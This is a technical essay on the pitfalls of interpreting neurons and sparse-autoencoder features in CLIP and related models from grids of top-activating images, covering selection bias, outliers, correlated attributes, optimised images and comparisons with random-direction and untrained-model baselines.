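OpenAI described the majority of RN50x4's neurons as readily interpretable. In a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer, the researchers judged 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%), 18% polysemantic with interpretable parts, and 6% uninterpretable. The interval accounts for sampling error, but not for the possibility that other people would have judged the same neurons differently. The researchers also acknowledged that such judgements are imprecise. They estimated that about 4% of neurons represent a geographic region under a conservative definition, and as much as 8% under a liberal one.

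*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* examined three neurons across their full range of activations, from most negative to most positive. The researchers divided each range into equal intervals and drew a fixed number of images from each. One of them sorted more than 1,500 images into categories without seeing the activations. For a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, more than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to him. Images with weaker activations included people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. Four images about black or gay rights all had strongly negative activations. Four images were too few to rely on, so the researchers collected twenty more from an image search without looking at their activations first, and these also had negative activations.

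Plots of this kind measure a neuron's selectivity but not its sensitivity, so they don't show how often it misses its concept. Suppose a collection of ten million images contains 1,000 photos of Trump, and half of them score near zero. Those 500 misses would be among millions of other images near zero, and a small sample from that interval would probably contain none of them. To get around this, the researchers also searched for photos of particular people speaking at a microphone and compared the median activation for each person.

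In the other study, from 2024, a researcher trained an SAE on ImageNet, using the class token from a late layer of a large CLIP vision transformer. Each published grid showed the sixteen images that most activated one feature, with themes such as France, taxidermy, and animals eating other animals. A web app let anyone browse the features and play a game of guessing a hidden image from its SAE activations alone. The researcher offered the game as an extra, but one commenter thought it deserved more prominence because it was the only evidence of interpretability that nobody could dismiss as cherry-picked. The hidden image determines which features appear, so the researcher can't pick the appealing ones.

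The researcher also tried to name the features without looking at images, by mapping each feature's direction into CLIP's shared space and finding the nearest ImageNet class name. This did not work at all, whether the direction came from the SAE's encoder or its decoder. The failure is only weak evidence against the labels, because the attempt took less than a day and ImageNet's class names describe objects, so none would fit a feature for France. But the labels still depended mainly on what people saw in the grids.

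### Only the extreme end

One of the three neurons in OpenAI's plots responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". Its strongest activations come from flags, country names, maps and other national symbols, but at medium activations the images are mostly of people of African descent. The researchers suggest that flags are strong but rare evidence of a region, while a person's apparent ethnicity is weak evidence present in every photo of people. Someone who saw only the top nine images would reasonably call it a neuron for the country or its region, and would miss what it usually responds to, including the part that matters most to anyone checking CLIP for racial bias.

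This can happen with any direction, because high activations are rare. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that the number of images tends to fall exponentially as activation rises. If the number halved with every standard deviation, about 1,000 times as many images would have activations around 10 standard deviations as around 20.

Gandelsman and colleagues found that each neuron's effect on CLIP's output, as they measured it, is significant for less than 2% of images. The many weak activations may therefore matter little to what CLIP does, which is some reason to concentrate on the strongest ones. But 2% of ImageNet's validation set is 1,000 images, and a grid of nine shows less than 1% of those.

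The most extreme images can also be odd ones. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, describe a feature for pale staining in tissue samples that may activate most strongly on empty slides. An empty slide is certainly pale, but it isn't what a pathologist means by weak staining. They measured how much this matters by having GPT-4.1 write a label for each feature from a selection of images, then use the label to predict which new images would activate the feature. On a score where guessing gives 50%, these were the results:

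| Images used to write the label | Synthetic faces | Tissue samples | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most extreme images | 64.1% | 63.6% | 65.0% |
| Random images above the best activation threshold | 65.0% | 69.9% | 71.2% |

The best threshold was the 80th percentile of activations for the synthetic faces, but only the 40th for the tissue samples and the 50th for the satellite images. The faces contain no outliers, which would explain why the extreme images did almost as well for them. None of these features came from CLIP, but the grids of placeholder pictures for CLIP's noise directions suggest that CLIP has the same problem with outliers.

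Readers can detect this error if the theme changes further down the ranking, but a few images from fixed percentiles may not be enough to show the change. In a collection of a million images, jumping from the top nine to the 99th percentile skips nearly 10,000 images, and the theme may change among them. Sampling at equal intervals of activation, as in OpenAI's plots, covers that gap. It takes more work, since the researchers had to check millions of images to fill the most extreme intervals.

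### Attributes that occur together

Suppose a direction responds only to dogs, and 80% of the dog photos in the collection were taken on grass. A grid of nine dog photos will then have grass in at least eight of them 44% of the time. The reader can't tell from such a grid whether the direction responds to the grass, the dog or both. A larger grid from the same collection will have the same mixture.

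The problem gets worse when the images are already similar. Gu and colleagues show a feature whose top images are of birds with pale tail feathers. The low-scoring images seem to support that reading, but the two sets also fit a feature for the tail's pose, the tail's prominence, or birds in flight. When they increased the feature and turned the result back into an image, the tail became whiter, which favours a more specific version of the pale-feather reading.

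In CLIP, the attribute that the images share can also be written text. In the grid for the 2024 SAE's Italy feature, one photo shows a dog, and its only visible connection with Italy is a watermarked web address ending in ".it". The same grid has a surprising number of ambulances, which the researcher attributed to ImageNet having a class for them. A reader who didn't know that might well conclude that the feature was related to ambulances, and might think the dog was a mistake.

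Spelling may also connect images that look unrelated. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes a neuron that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The paper calls such neurons "conjoined" because their concepts overlap superficially in one form, such as text, and then spread out in different directions. It does not rule out coincidence, since two concepts could overlap in so many ways.

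One way to separate attributes is to find images that have one without the other, such as dogs indoors and empty lawns. If indoor dogs score as highly as outdoor ones and empty lawns score near zero, the grass was incidental. This is easier to do with a specific alternative in mind than to automate. When Meissen and colleagues added random low-activation images to the evidence for each label, the labels' scores rose by 0.6 to 3.9 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Adding real images chosen to be close to the top ones in every respect except the concept made the labels worse than using no contrasting images. The researchers take this as a sign that real images that differ in just one respect are rare.

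### Grids chosen for display

An SAE for CLIP can have tens of thousands of features. If only 1% of 32,768 features had a striking grid, there would be 327 to choose from, far more than any paper needs. A paper could therefore show only genuine grids and still mislead readers about the SAE as a whole.

The 2024 SAE is a good example because its author published the statistics as well as the grids. Almost all of its features belonged to a cluster that activated very rarely and on images from unrelated classes. The features with clear themes came from the small remainder. A dictionary a quarter of the size gave much the same result. The author suspected that the dictionary was too large, and that ImageNet was too narrow for CLIP, which had learned from far more varied images. The grids for France and taxidermy are therefore evidence that *some* features of this SAE have clear themes, but not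 that most do.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* is also open about its selection. The researchers selected the neurons in its main figure and sorted them into families by hand, using whichever kind of optimised image illustrated each neuron best. The paper notes that its list of texts matching the emotion neurons is cherry-picked from 28. The sample of 50 is much better evidence of how common interpretable neurons are than the main figure is, though the figure is more impressive.

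Software can also select images within a single grid, without anyone intending to mislead. One existing labelling method takes a feature's top images and keeps the ones most similar to each other, which makes the grid look uniform whatever the feature responds to. When Meissen and colleagues tried this kind of selection, the labels scored 63.5% for tissue samples and 64.5% for satellite images, about the same as labels based on the most extreme images.

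A page of coherent grids gives little evidence about the directions not shown unless the paper states how many directions the researchers examined and how they chose which to show. A modest random sample that includes the failures is better evidence. If 20 features drawn at random all have coherent grids, one can be 95% confident that at least 86% of the features in the dictionary do, provided the judgement of coherence is sound.

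### Evidence from elsewhere in the image

Grids for vision transformers often mark the patches where the feature is most active. The marks usually help, but they can point the reader to the wrong part of the image. By the later layers, attention has moved information between patches many times, so a patch's vector may depend on something on the other side of the image.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) give an example from CLIP's ViT-L/14 in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*. A feature they call "Despair" is most active on a patch of background floor, so someone looking at the marked patches would see only floor. They traced that activation back through the SAE and the vision transformer to estimate how much each part of the image contributed to it. The patches with the largest estimated contributions showed spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They report that the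 feature fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face.

To check that their method finds the patches that contribute most to a feature's activation, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and added patches from the original one at a time. Adding them in order of estimated contribution restored the activation much better than adding them in order of the feature's activation at each patch. They also sorted the first 100 SAE features in each layer by hand. Mismatches between the active patches and the contributing ones were rare before layer 9 and peaked at about 14% of features in layer 22. They acknowledge that this sorting was subjective, but if the figure is roughly right, marked patches are a reasonable guide for most features and misleading for a substantial minority.

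Even when the marks are in the right place, the label may not say how much of the image the feature uses. A feature with a grid full of dogs might combine evidence from the whole animal, or it might respond to any patch of fur. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, call this the feature's information scope. To measure it, they take an image and cut out two overlapping crops, one shifted by a single patch across and down. The patches in the overlap are identical in both crops, pixel for pixel. Only their positions and a thin strip of surroundings differ. The researchers then compare where the feature is active in the two versions of the overlap:

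$$\mathrm{CDS}=\frac{1}{k\,D}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\mathrm{EMD}\big(M_1^{(m)},\,M_2^{(m)}\big)$$

This is the Contextual Dependency Score. $M_1^{(m)}$ and $M_2^{(m)}$ are the feature's activation maps for the two crops of image $m$, each scaled to sum to 1. EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the average distance that activation would have to travel to turn one map into the other. $D$ is the diagonal of the overlap, and $k$ is the number of top images used, which was five. For ViT-L/14, the overlap is 15 by 15 patches, so $D$ is about 21.2. If all the activation stays on the same patch, the score is 0. If it all moves to a patch 6 columns and 8 rows away, the distance is 10 patches and the score is 0.47.

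Most features scored low, meaning their activation stayed attached to the same content. Depending on the CLIP model, 15% to 32% of features scored above a threshold that Ro and colleagues set from that model's distribution of scores. These features were active mainly on outlier tokens, a small number of patches with unusually long vectors. Earlier work had found that such patches tend to lie in plain background areas and carry information about the whole image. The top images of the high-scoring features often look less alike, although some share a broad theme. A person sorting grids by eye would probably discard many of these features as meaningless, even though some may represent something about the whole scene.

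Removal experiments on ViT-L/14's patch vectors partly support this interpretation. Removing the low-scoring features cut a simple classifier's score for labelling image regions from 26.7 to 13.9, while removing the high-scoring ones only lowered it to 26.4. This fits the idea that low-scoring features carry local detail. The evidence that high-scoring features carry useful global information is less clear, because removing them slightly *improved* ImageNet accuracy in all three models. A feature's score also measures how far its activation moves rather than how much of the image it uses. A feature that combined evidence from a whole dog but always peaked on its head would get a low score, so the distinction between dog and fur would still need a separate check.

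Marked patches are suspect when they fall on empty background or on a different part of the subject in each image. Shifting the crop by one patch is an easy check. If the mark jumps, there is little reason to keep trying to name what is under it.

### Concepts that fill several dimensions

A single direction can represent the degree to which a concept is present, but many concepts also vary in other ways. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) gives the example of a tree, which can be a sapling or a redwood, green or bare, a birch or a pine. If a model stores this variation, the concept may fill a plane or a larger region of activation space, and a grid for any one direction will show only part of it.

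Suppose that a model represents trees in a plane, with the season as the angle. Here are four invented photos and their scores on the direction $(1, 0)$:

| Photo | Position in the plane | Score on (1, 0) | Distance from origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| tree in summer | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| tree in autumn | (0, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| bare tree in winter | (−3, 0) | −3 | 3 |
| empty beach | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The grid for this direction would contain summer trees, and "green tree" would seem like a good label. But the autumn tree scores the same as the beach, even though the model represents the autumn tree as a tree just as strongly as it does the summer trees. Distance from the origin identifies all three trees, but no single direction does.

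*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method related to the SAE for concepts like this. Its block-sparse featurizer has a dictionary of small groups of directions, called blocks, and represents each activation vector using only a few blocks. The length of a block's contribution measures how strongly the concept is present, and its position within the block indicates which version of the concept is present. In DINOv3, a vision model trained without captions, blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when sixteen were available. One block, for example, ranged from leafy cabbages to cauliflower florets.

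The clearest case comes from GoogLeNet's curve detectors. Individual neurons respond to curves at particular angles, and SAE features fill many of the gaps between them, so the grids suggest a collection of separate concepts. But a single block covered every angle, so the neurons and SAE features appear to be slices of one continuous representation. Each grid is accurate for its own slice, but it would be wrong to count the slices as separate discoveries or to conclude from one grid that the model only detects curves facing left.

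*Structuring Sparsity* also tested the methods on data with known answers. An ordinary SAE recovered about 53% of the variation in each concept, and the block methods recovered 93% to 97%. The researchers generated the data from the same assumptions their methods make, so the gap shows what can go wrong with an SAE, not how often it does. They didn't test CLIP, and the closest CLIP example is an anecdote from OpenAI. CLIP could often recognise that a photo was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes which neighbourhood, but OpenAI's researchers found no San Francisco neuron. The city also didn't seem to break down into simpler concepts such as "California" and "city". They guessed that the information lay along some other direction or in a more complicated shape.

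Someone with several grids can look for signs of this. One sign is that several related directions have grids that show neighbouring versions of the same thing, such as an object from different angles. Another is that versions missing from a grid turn up in the middle or at the bottom of the ranking. In either case, plotting the images by their scores on two or three related directions together will show more than another grid.

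### Optimised images

An optimised image doesn't depend on which photos happen to be in a collection, but the model may process it quite differently from a photo. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the last layer of GoogLeNet, where each unit stands for a known class. If an optimised image for "cat" shows which features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photos of cats do.

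The researchers therefore compared activations layer by layer, using rank correlation. They scaled the scores so that 1 meant as similar as two photos of the same class, and 0 meant as similar as two photos of different classes. The optimised images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third. Before that, the activations for an optimised cat were no more similar to those for photos of cats than to those for photos of pizzas or aeroplanes.

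Some difference in the earliest layers is harmless, because an image can show a cat without having the colours and textures of a photo. The low scores in the middle layers, which are supposed to detect parts of objects, are harder to dismiss. The test covered one older method on one network, so it doesn't show how MACO or VITAL would do, or what happens in CLIP. VITAL would have an advantage, because it is designed to match the activations of real images. Geirhos and colleagues stress that a method can pass the test and still be untrustworthy, although failing it is evidence against the method.

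Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what optimised images can guarantee. Suppose a perfect method finds the inputs that produce a unit's highest and lowest activations, and gives both values. Someone predicting the unit's activation on a new image can always guess the midpoint of those values, and the error will never exceed half the range. They proved that, without further knowledge of the unit, no way of using this information can guarantee a smaller error.

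A unit with a single input between 0 and 1 shows why. Suppose its activation never falls as the input rises, and goes from 0 at one end to 1 at the other. One such unit might stay close to 0 until just before the end, while another might jump close to 1 just after the start. Both have the same highest and lowest points, so someone who sees only those points must make the same prediction for both. At the midpoint, one activation is near 0 and the other near 1, so the prediction will be wrong by about half the range for at least one of them. The result holds for neural networks in general, including trained ones. Someone with only those points can't even guarantee a correct answer about whether a new image's activation will be closer to the highest or the lowest. The exceptions are very simple functions, such as a straight line with one input.

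This result covers the worst case. Real units may be much more predictable than the ones in the proof, and people who saw MACO's images did predict a network's responses better than people who hadn't. But the proof does show that we can't rely on the optimised image alone. Much the same reasoning applies to a grid of real images, which also shows only the top of the activation range. Models from someone else call for extra caution, because a person who can modify a model can make its optimised images misleading without noticeably changing how it handles ordinary photos.

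### What grids are good for

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to explore a model, always alongside real examples, but not to confirm a claim about it. That is a sensible rule for activation grids too. Grids are very useful for exploring because a researcher who has saved the activation vectors for a collection can look at hundreds of directions in an afternoon.

Some patterns found by eye suggest predictions that an experiment can test. Among CLIP neurons that seemed sensitive to text, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* identified one that responded to waste containers and also to words such as "trash" and "garbage". If CLIP's classification depended on such neurons, writing "trash" on a photo of something else should make CLIP classify it as a waste container. When the word was added to 1,000 ImageNet photos, a classifier built on CLIP's activations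 chose "waste container" for 95.4% of them. Two other attacks found in the same way were less reliable. "Meow" produced a Siamese cat 46.5% of the time, and dollar signs produced a piggy bank 36.4% of the time.

Grids can also show a concept that nobody has a name for. Methods that label directions from a list of phrases can't find anything that isn't on the list, and probably nobody would have thought to include "animals eating other animals". Free descriptions lose information too. In the prediction test by Gu and colleagues, a feature's top images were a better guide than the description GPT-5.6-Terra wrote from them. Anyone who publishes a label should therefore publish the grid with it, so that readers can see what the label leaves out.

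## Comparing with random directions

A grid whose nine photos share a theme is evidence for a special direction only if ordinary directions tend to have less coherent grids. Researchers have checked this since 2013 by drawing directions at random and making their grids in the same way, but their results seem at first to contradict each other.

### Neurons against random directions

The dispute began when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, questioned the habit of interpreting a neuron by its top images, which assumes that neurons are better directions to examine than any others. To test this assumption, they compared rows of top images for neurons and for random directions in two networks, a handwritten-digit classifier and AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. None of the images had been used in training.

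The rows for random directions looked about as meaningful as the rows for neurons. In the digit network, the row for one neuron showed digits with a round lower stroke, mostly 0s, 5s and 6s, while the row for one random direction showed 2s with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the activation space as a whole rather than in its individual coordinates. But they gave only a few example rows for each network, they didn't report how many directions they looked at, and nobody else rated the rows.

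Four years later, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced judgement by eye with a measurement. They assembled a collection of images called Broden, in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They then compared the marked regions $M$ with the regions $L$ that carried a concept's label, adding up over all the images:

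$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\sum |M\cap L|}{\sum |M\cup L|}$$

Intersection over union measures how well two areas match, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. A neuron counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if this value exceeded 0.04. This threshold is lenient because two areas of equal size pass it if they share about 8% of their area. A layer's result was the number of different concepts its neurons detected.

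Bau and colleagues applied this to the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They then multiplied the layer's activation vectors by a random rotation matrix $Q$, so that each new coordinate was the score on a random direction. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, and smaller rotations reduced the number by less.

The rotation doesn't destroy any information, because the next layer can undo it by multiplying by $Q^{\top}$. In the longer journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also retrained the layers above the rotation. The network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without the rotation. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and both lost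 many of their detectors. So a network can work about as well in a random basis, but training had produced neurons that matched Broden's concepts more often than random directions do.

The 80% figure counts distinct concepts, so ten rotated coordinates that all matched "sky" would count only once. The share of directions that match any concept may have fallen by less. The figure also omits concepts that aren't in Broden.

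*Feature Visualization*, which mainly used GoogLeNet, took a position in between, finding that random directions often seem interpretable, but at a lower rate than neurons. It based this on the researchers' experience, gave no numbers, and showed hand-picked random directions.

I don't think these findings conflict as much as they appear to, because they concern different claims.

Szegedy's rows show only the top images for a direction, so they test whether it is coherent. Bau's measurement covers every image in the collection and penalises a direction for responding outside the labelled concept, which comes closer to testing whether it is selective. Zhou and colleagues show a random direction whose top images look like a highly consistent set of heads, but it matches the "head" label over the whole collection less well than the best single neuron does.

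The advantage of neurons may carry over to CLIP's MLPs, which apply a nonlinear function to each neuron, as AlexNet does. There is less reason to expect it in the vectors that pass between CLIP's layers.

### Why a random grid can look coherent

A trained network maps similar images to similar activation vectors, so the images form clusters. Some cluster must lie furthest along any given direction, and its images will fill most of the top ranks even if the direction is unrelated to what they have in common.

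Take 1,000 classes of 50 images each, the size of ImageNet's validation set, and score them all on one random direction. Suppose that the class averages are spread along the direction with a standard deviation of 1, and that the images in each class are spread around their average with a standard deviation of 0.5. (These numbers are invented, and both spreads follow a normal distribution.)

The highest of the 1,000 class averages will typically be about 3.24, and the next two about 2.95 and 2.79. An image needs a score of about 3.88 to reach the top nine. That score is 1.28 within-class standard deviations above the leading class's average. In a normal distribution, 10% of values lie above that point, so about five of the leading class's 50 images reach the top nine. The second class contributes about 1.6 images, the third about 0.7, and the other 997 classes about 1.7 in total.

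The result varies from one direction to another. If two classes are almost level at the front, the larger group may have only three or four images. If one class is far ahead, it can fill eight of the nine places. It also depends heavily on how tightly the images cluster:

| Spread within each class | Share of all variation that is between classes | Images in the top nine from the best-represented class |
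|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 94% | about 7 |
| 0.5 | 80% | about 5 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 or 3 |
| 2 | 20% | 1 or 2 |

As the spread within classes grows, unusual images from many classes score higher than typical images from the leading class, and the grid loses its theme. Anyone with labelled images can calculate these spreads for a layer of CLIP and roughly estimate how coherent its random grids will be.

In a real model, the other images may fit the theme too, because related classes have similar vectors. If the leading class is a breed of dog, the runners-up may well be other breeds.

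Images further down the ranking show that the direction is not at all selective, though it is fairly coherent. With a within-class spread of 0.5, about 630 images score above 2.5. The leading class fills more than half of the grid but accounts for only 47 of those images, or 7%.

The random direction is also not close to the model's own direction for the class. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 50,000 random directions to a given target typically has a cosine of only about 0.15 with it, an angle of 81 degrees. The theme comes from the clustering, and almost any direction will have one if the clusters are tight enough. This may be why the digit rows in Szegedy's paper looked so good. With only ten digits and about a thousand test images of each, it is easy to get a row of very similar 2s.

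### The same illusion in a language model

The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the last layer of BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a vector. They collected the ten highest-scoring sentences for neurons and for random directions, and drew other sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-scoring or random.

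| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns were also about equally strong for both groups, covering an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions. However, the sample was small, and the 95% interval for the difference between neurons and random directions runs from about 22 points in favour of random directions to 19 points in favour of neurons, so neurons could still have had a useful advantage. The gap between random directions and random sentences is far too large to be due to chance in sampling.

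Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to the clustering described above, which they call local semantic coherence. They also found that a neuron's pattern depended on which collection the text came from. For one neuron, the top sentences from a question-and-answer site were questions about the meaning of songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages described events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Across four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

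Each text collection occupied its own region of BERT's activation space, so a different cluster lay furthest along a given direction in each. The same could happen in CLIP with ImageNet photos, medical scans and satellite images. If the theme of a direction's top images changes completely from one collection to another, the theme probably comes from the images rather than the direction. But in BERT, some words became steadily more or less common along a neuron's whole range, which suggests that some directions do track a concept.

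Clustering can also inflate scores based on how similar a direction's top images are. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used the average similarity of the top five images to compare neurons with directions from several algorithms, in an early layer of an image classifier. The best algorithm was k-means, which sorts activation vectors into clusters and uses the centre of each as a direction. Klindt and colleagues took its success as support for superposition. The result is consistent with superposition, but a direction that points at the centre of a cluster will tend to have similar top images whether or not the network represents the cluster as a concept.

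### Choosing a baseline

"Random" can mean several things here, and each kind of baseline rules out a different explanation for a good grid.

| Baseline | How to make it | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled images | Fill each grid with images drawn at random | The collection has few themes, or viewers find patterns in anything |
| Uniform random directions | Draw every direction with equal probability | Any direction in this space gives a coherent grid |
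| Covariance-matched directions | Draw directions that favour the dimensions where activations vary most | The direction only follows the largest variations in the data |
| Rotated basis | Multiply all activation vectors by one random rotation | A layer's neurons are no better than any other set of axes |
| Untrained network | Repeat the whole procedure on a copy with random weights | The theme comes from the pixels or the architecture, not from training |
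| SAE with frozen random parts | Train an SAE while holding some of its weights at random values | The rest of the SAE can produce the result without those weights |

Shuffled images are the weakest baseline because they completely break the link between the images and the model. Bolukbasi's random sentences were the same kind of baseline, and the random directions beat them easily. A researcher who compared CLIP's features only with shuffled images would therefore learn very little about whether the features are special.

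The difference between uniform and covariance-matched directions matters when a few dimensions hold most of the variance. Suppose a layer has 500 dimensions, of which 10 have a variance of 10 and the other 490 have a variance of 0.1. On average, a uniform random direction has only 2% of its squared length in the 10 high-variance dimensions, but those dimensions still produce about 67% of the variance in its scores. The other 33% comes from the low-variance dimensions, which may be mostly noise.

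To make a covariance-matched direction, we draw a vector from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations, then scale it to length 1. In the example, such a direction has about 67% of its squared length in the 10 large dimensions, which produce more than 99% of the variance in its scores. If those dimensions separate animals from buildings, the direction's grid will probably show that separation too. An SAE feature that beats uniform directions but not covariance-matched ones may only be benefiting from the same broad divisions, so it makes sense to compare features with both kinds of direction.

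A rotated basis is a set of uniform random directions that are all perpendicular to each other. It suits questions about a whole layer of neurons because it has as many directions as the layer has neurons and keeps all the information in the layer's activations. It is less well suited to an SAE, whose dictionary has more directions than that.

Random directions should be tested on the same layer and the same images as the learned ones, with the same rule for removing duplicates. If a paper shows the best nine grids from a dictionary of 32,768 features, they should be compared with the best nine from 32,768 random directions, not with nine arbitrary ones. Thresholds also matter if the comparison goes beyond top images, because an SAE feature may be active on 0.1% of images, while a random direction gives every image a score. Setting a cut-off so that the random direction is also active on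 0.1% of images makes the two more comparable.

### Untrained networks

Random directions in a trained model can't show whether a theme is due to training, because the clusters themselves may come from training. Testing that requires a model with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* is the most thorough comparison of this kind, though it covers language models. It uses SAEs trained on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, on the same models before any training, and on copies whose weights were replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

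A language model described 100 sampled features from each SAE, based on the text that activated each feature most. It then tried to tell, from the description alone, whether highlighted words in other passages had really activated the feature. The scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest Pythia model, but the randomised versions scored lower in small models. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues, who had earlier found that their scores separated trained from random models with a single layer. In a control that replaced the vector for each word with fresh noise every time the word appeared, scores were close to chance.

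The trained and randomised models did differ on one measurement, how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. Features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, while features in the randomised models tended to respond to one word or a few at every layer. A feature that is active only on the word "court" gets a good score because it is easy to describe and predict. But a model can have this feature without training, because random weights are enough to keep "court" distinct from other words.

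The researchers conclude that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs on trained models find more than this, but they don't claim that the SAEs find nothing more.

Colours and layouts could play the same role in an untrained CLIP as single words do in a randomised language model, so we should compare what the grids show as well as how many look coherent. A grid like the one for OpenAI's spider neuron, which mixes photos, drawings and written words, would be very hard to explain by pixel similarity. We should also report how the model was randomised, because Pythia copies with matched weight sizes resembled the trained models more closely on several SAE measures than copies from before training did.

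### SAEs with frozen random parts

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) compared SAE features in Pythia-70M with baselines that included random directions. It scored each feature by how well a language model could predict its activations from a description the model had written. The SAE features scored higher than the baselines. Scoring on strongly activating text might have favoured the SAE, so the paper also scored the features on randomly chosen text. All the scores fell, but the SAE features still did better, especially in the early layers.

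Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set a harder test. Instead of using bare random directions, they trained SAEs in which some of the weights had to stay random:

- With a **frozen decoder**, the dictionary directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when to activate each one.
- With a **frozen encoder**, the weights that read each feature from the activation vector are random, but the SAE learns the activation thresholds and the dictionary directions.
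- With a **soft-frozen decoder**, the dictionary directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. Their headline results come from a middle layer of Gemma, and use whichever baseline did best on each measure:

| Measure | What it tests | Fully trained | Best baseline |
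|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | How well the SAE reconstructs activation vectors | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | Whether a language model can use a feature's description to predict which texts activate it | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | How well the single best feature identifies a known concept, such as a text's language | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | Whether changing features alters one fact and leaves others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

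On this evidence, a good score on any of these measures isn't enough to show that an SAE has found the model's own features. An experiment with artificial data supports the same conclusion. Korznikov and colleagues generated activation vectors from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, using some directions far more often than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them frequently used ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

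But the near-ties don't show that SAE features are meaningless, because all three baselines learn something that affects the grids. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder still learns, and the encoder determines the ranking in a feature's grid. Good descriptions for these features therefore don't show that random directions make good grids. The frozen encoder is the closest match to a random-direction grid, and it did much worse on interpretability. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5.

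The soft-frozen decoder, which had the best interpretability score, is also less random than it sounds. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to it, because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A soft-frozen direction can therefore move a long way towards a given feature, although Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that it has practically no chance of matching one exactly. When they raised the minimum cosine with the starting point to 0.95, which allows a cosine of up to 0.31 with a perpendicular direction, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. With completely random dictionary directions, the editing score was at most 0.56.

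No single baseline matched the fully trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder had the best probing score, and the soft-frozen decoder had the best editing score. Over three training runs of each SAE, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for editing. Training the frozen parts usually helped, though often not by much. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

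### Comparing grids blind

The most important comparison for activation grids, and one of the simplest, is between learned directions and random ones. Researchers can make grids for a random sample of learned directions and for the same number of random directions, mix them up, and ask people which ones have a clear theme. The raters mustn't know which grids are which, because someone who expects a learned feature to mean something will look harder for the meaning.

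Suppose raters judge 70 of 100 learned grids and 45 of 100 random grids interpretable. (These ratings are invented.) The difference is 25 percentage points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times 0.30}{100}+\frac{0.45\times 0.55}{100}}\approx 0.068.$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 12 to 38 points. The learned directions clearly produce interpretable grids more often than random ones do. But "70% of features are interpretable" would be a misleading summary, because nearly half of the random directions passed the same test. Passing is weak evidence about any one direction, since it multiplies the odds that the direction came from the learned group by only about 1.6.

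With 20 grids of each kind and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −5 to 55 points, so the study couldn't rule out zero difference. With 400 of each, it would run from about 18 to 32. Adding raters doesn't have the same effect as adding grids. If ten people rate the same 200 grids, there are 2,000 ratings but still only 100 learned directions and 100 random ones, so the calculation should use one combined result per grid.

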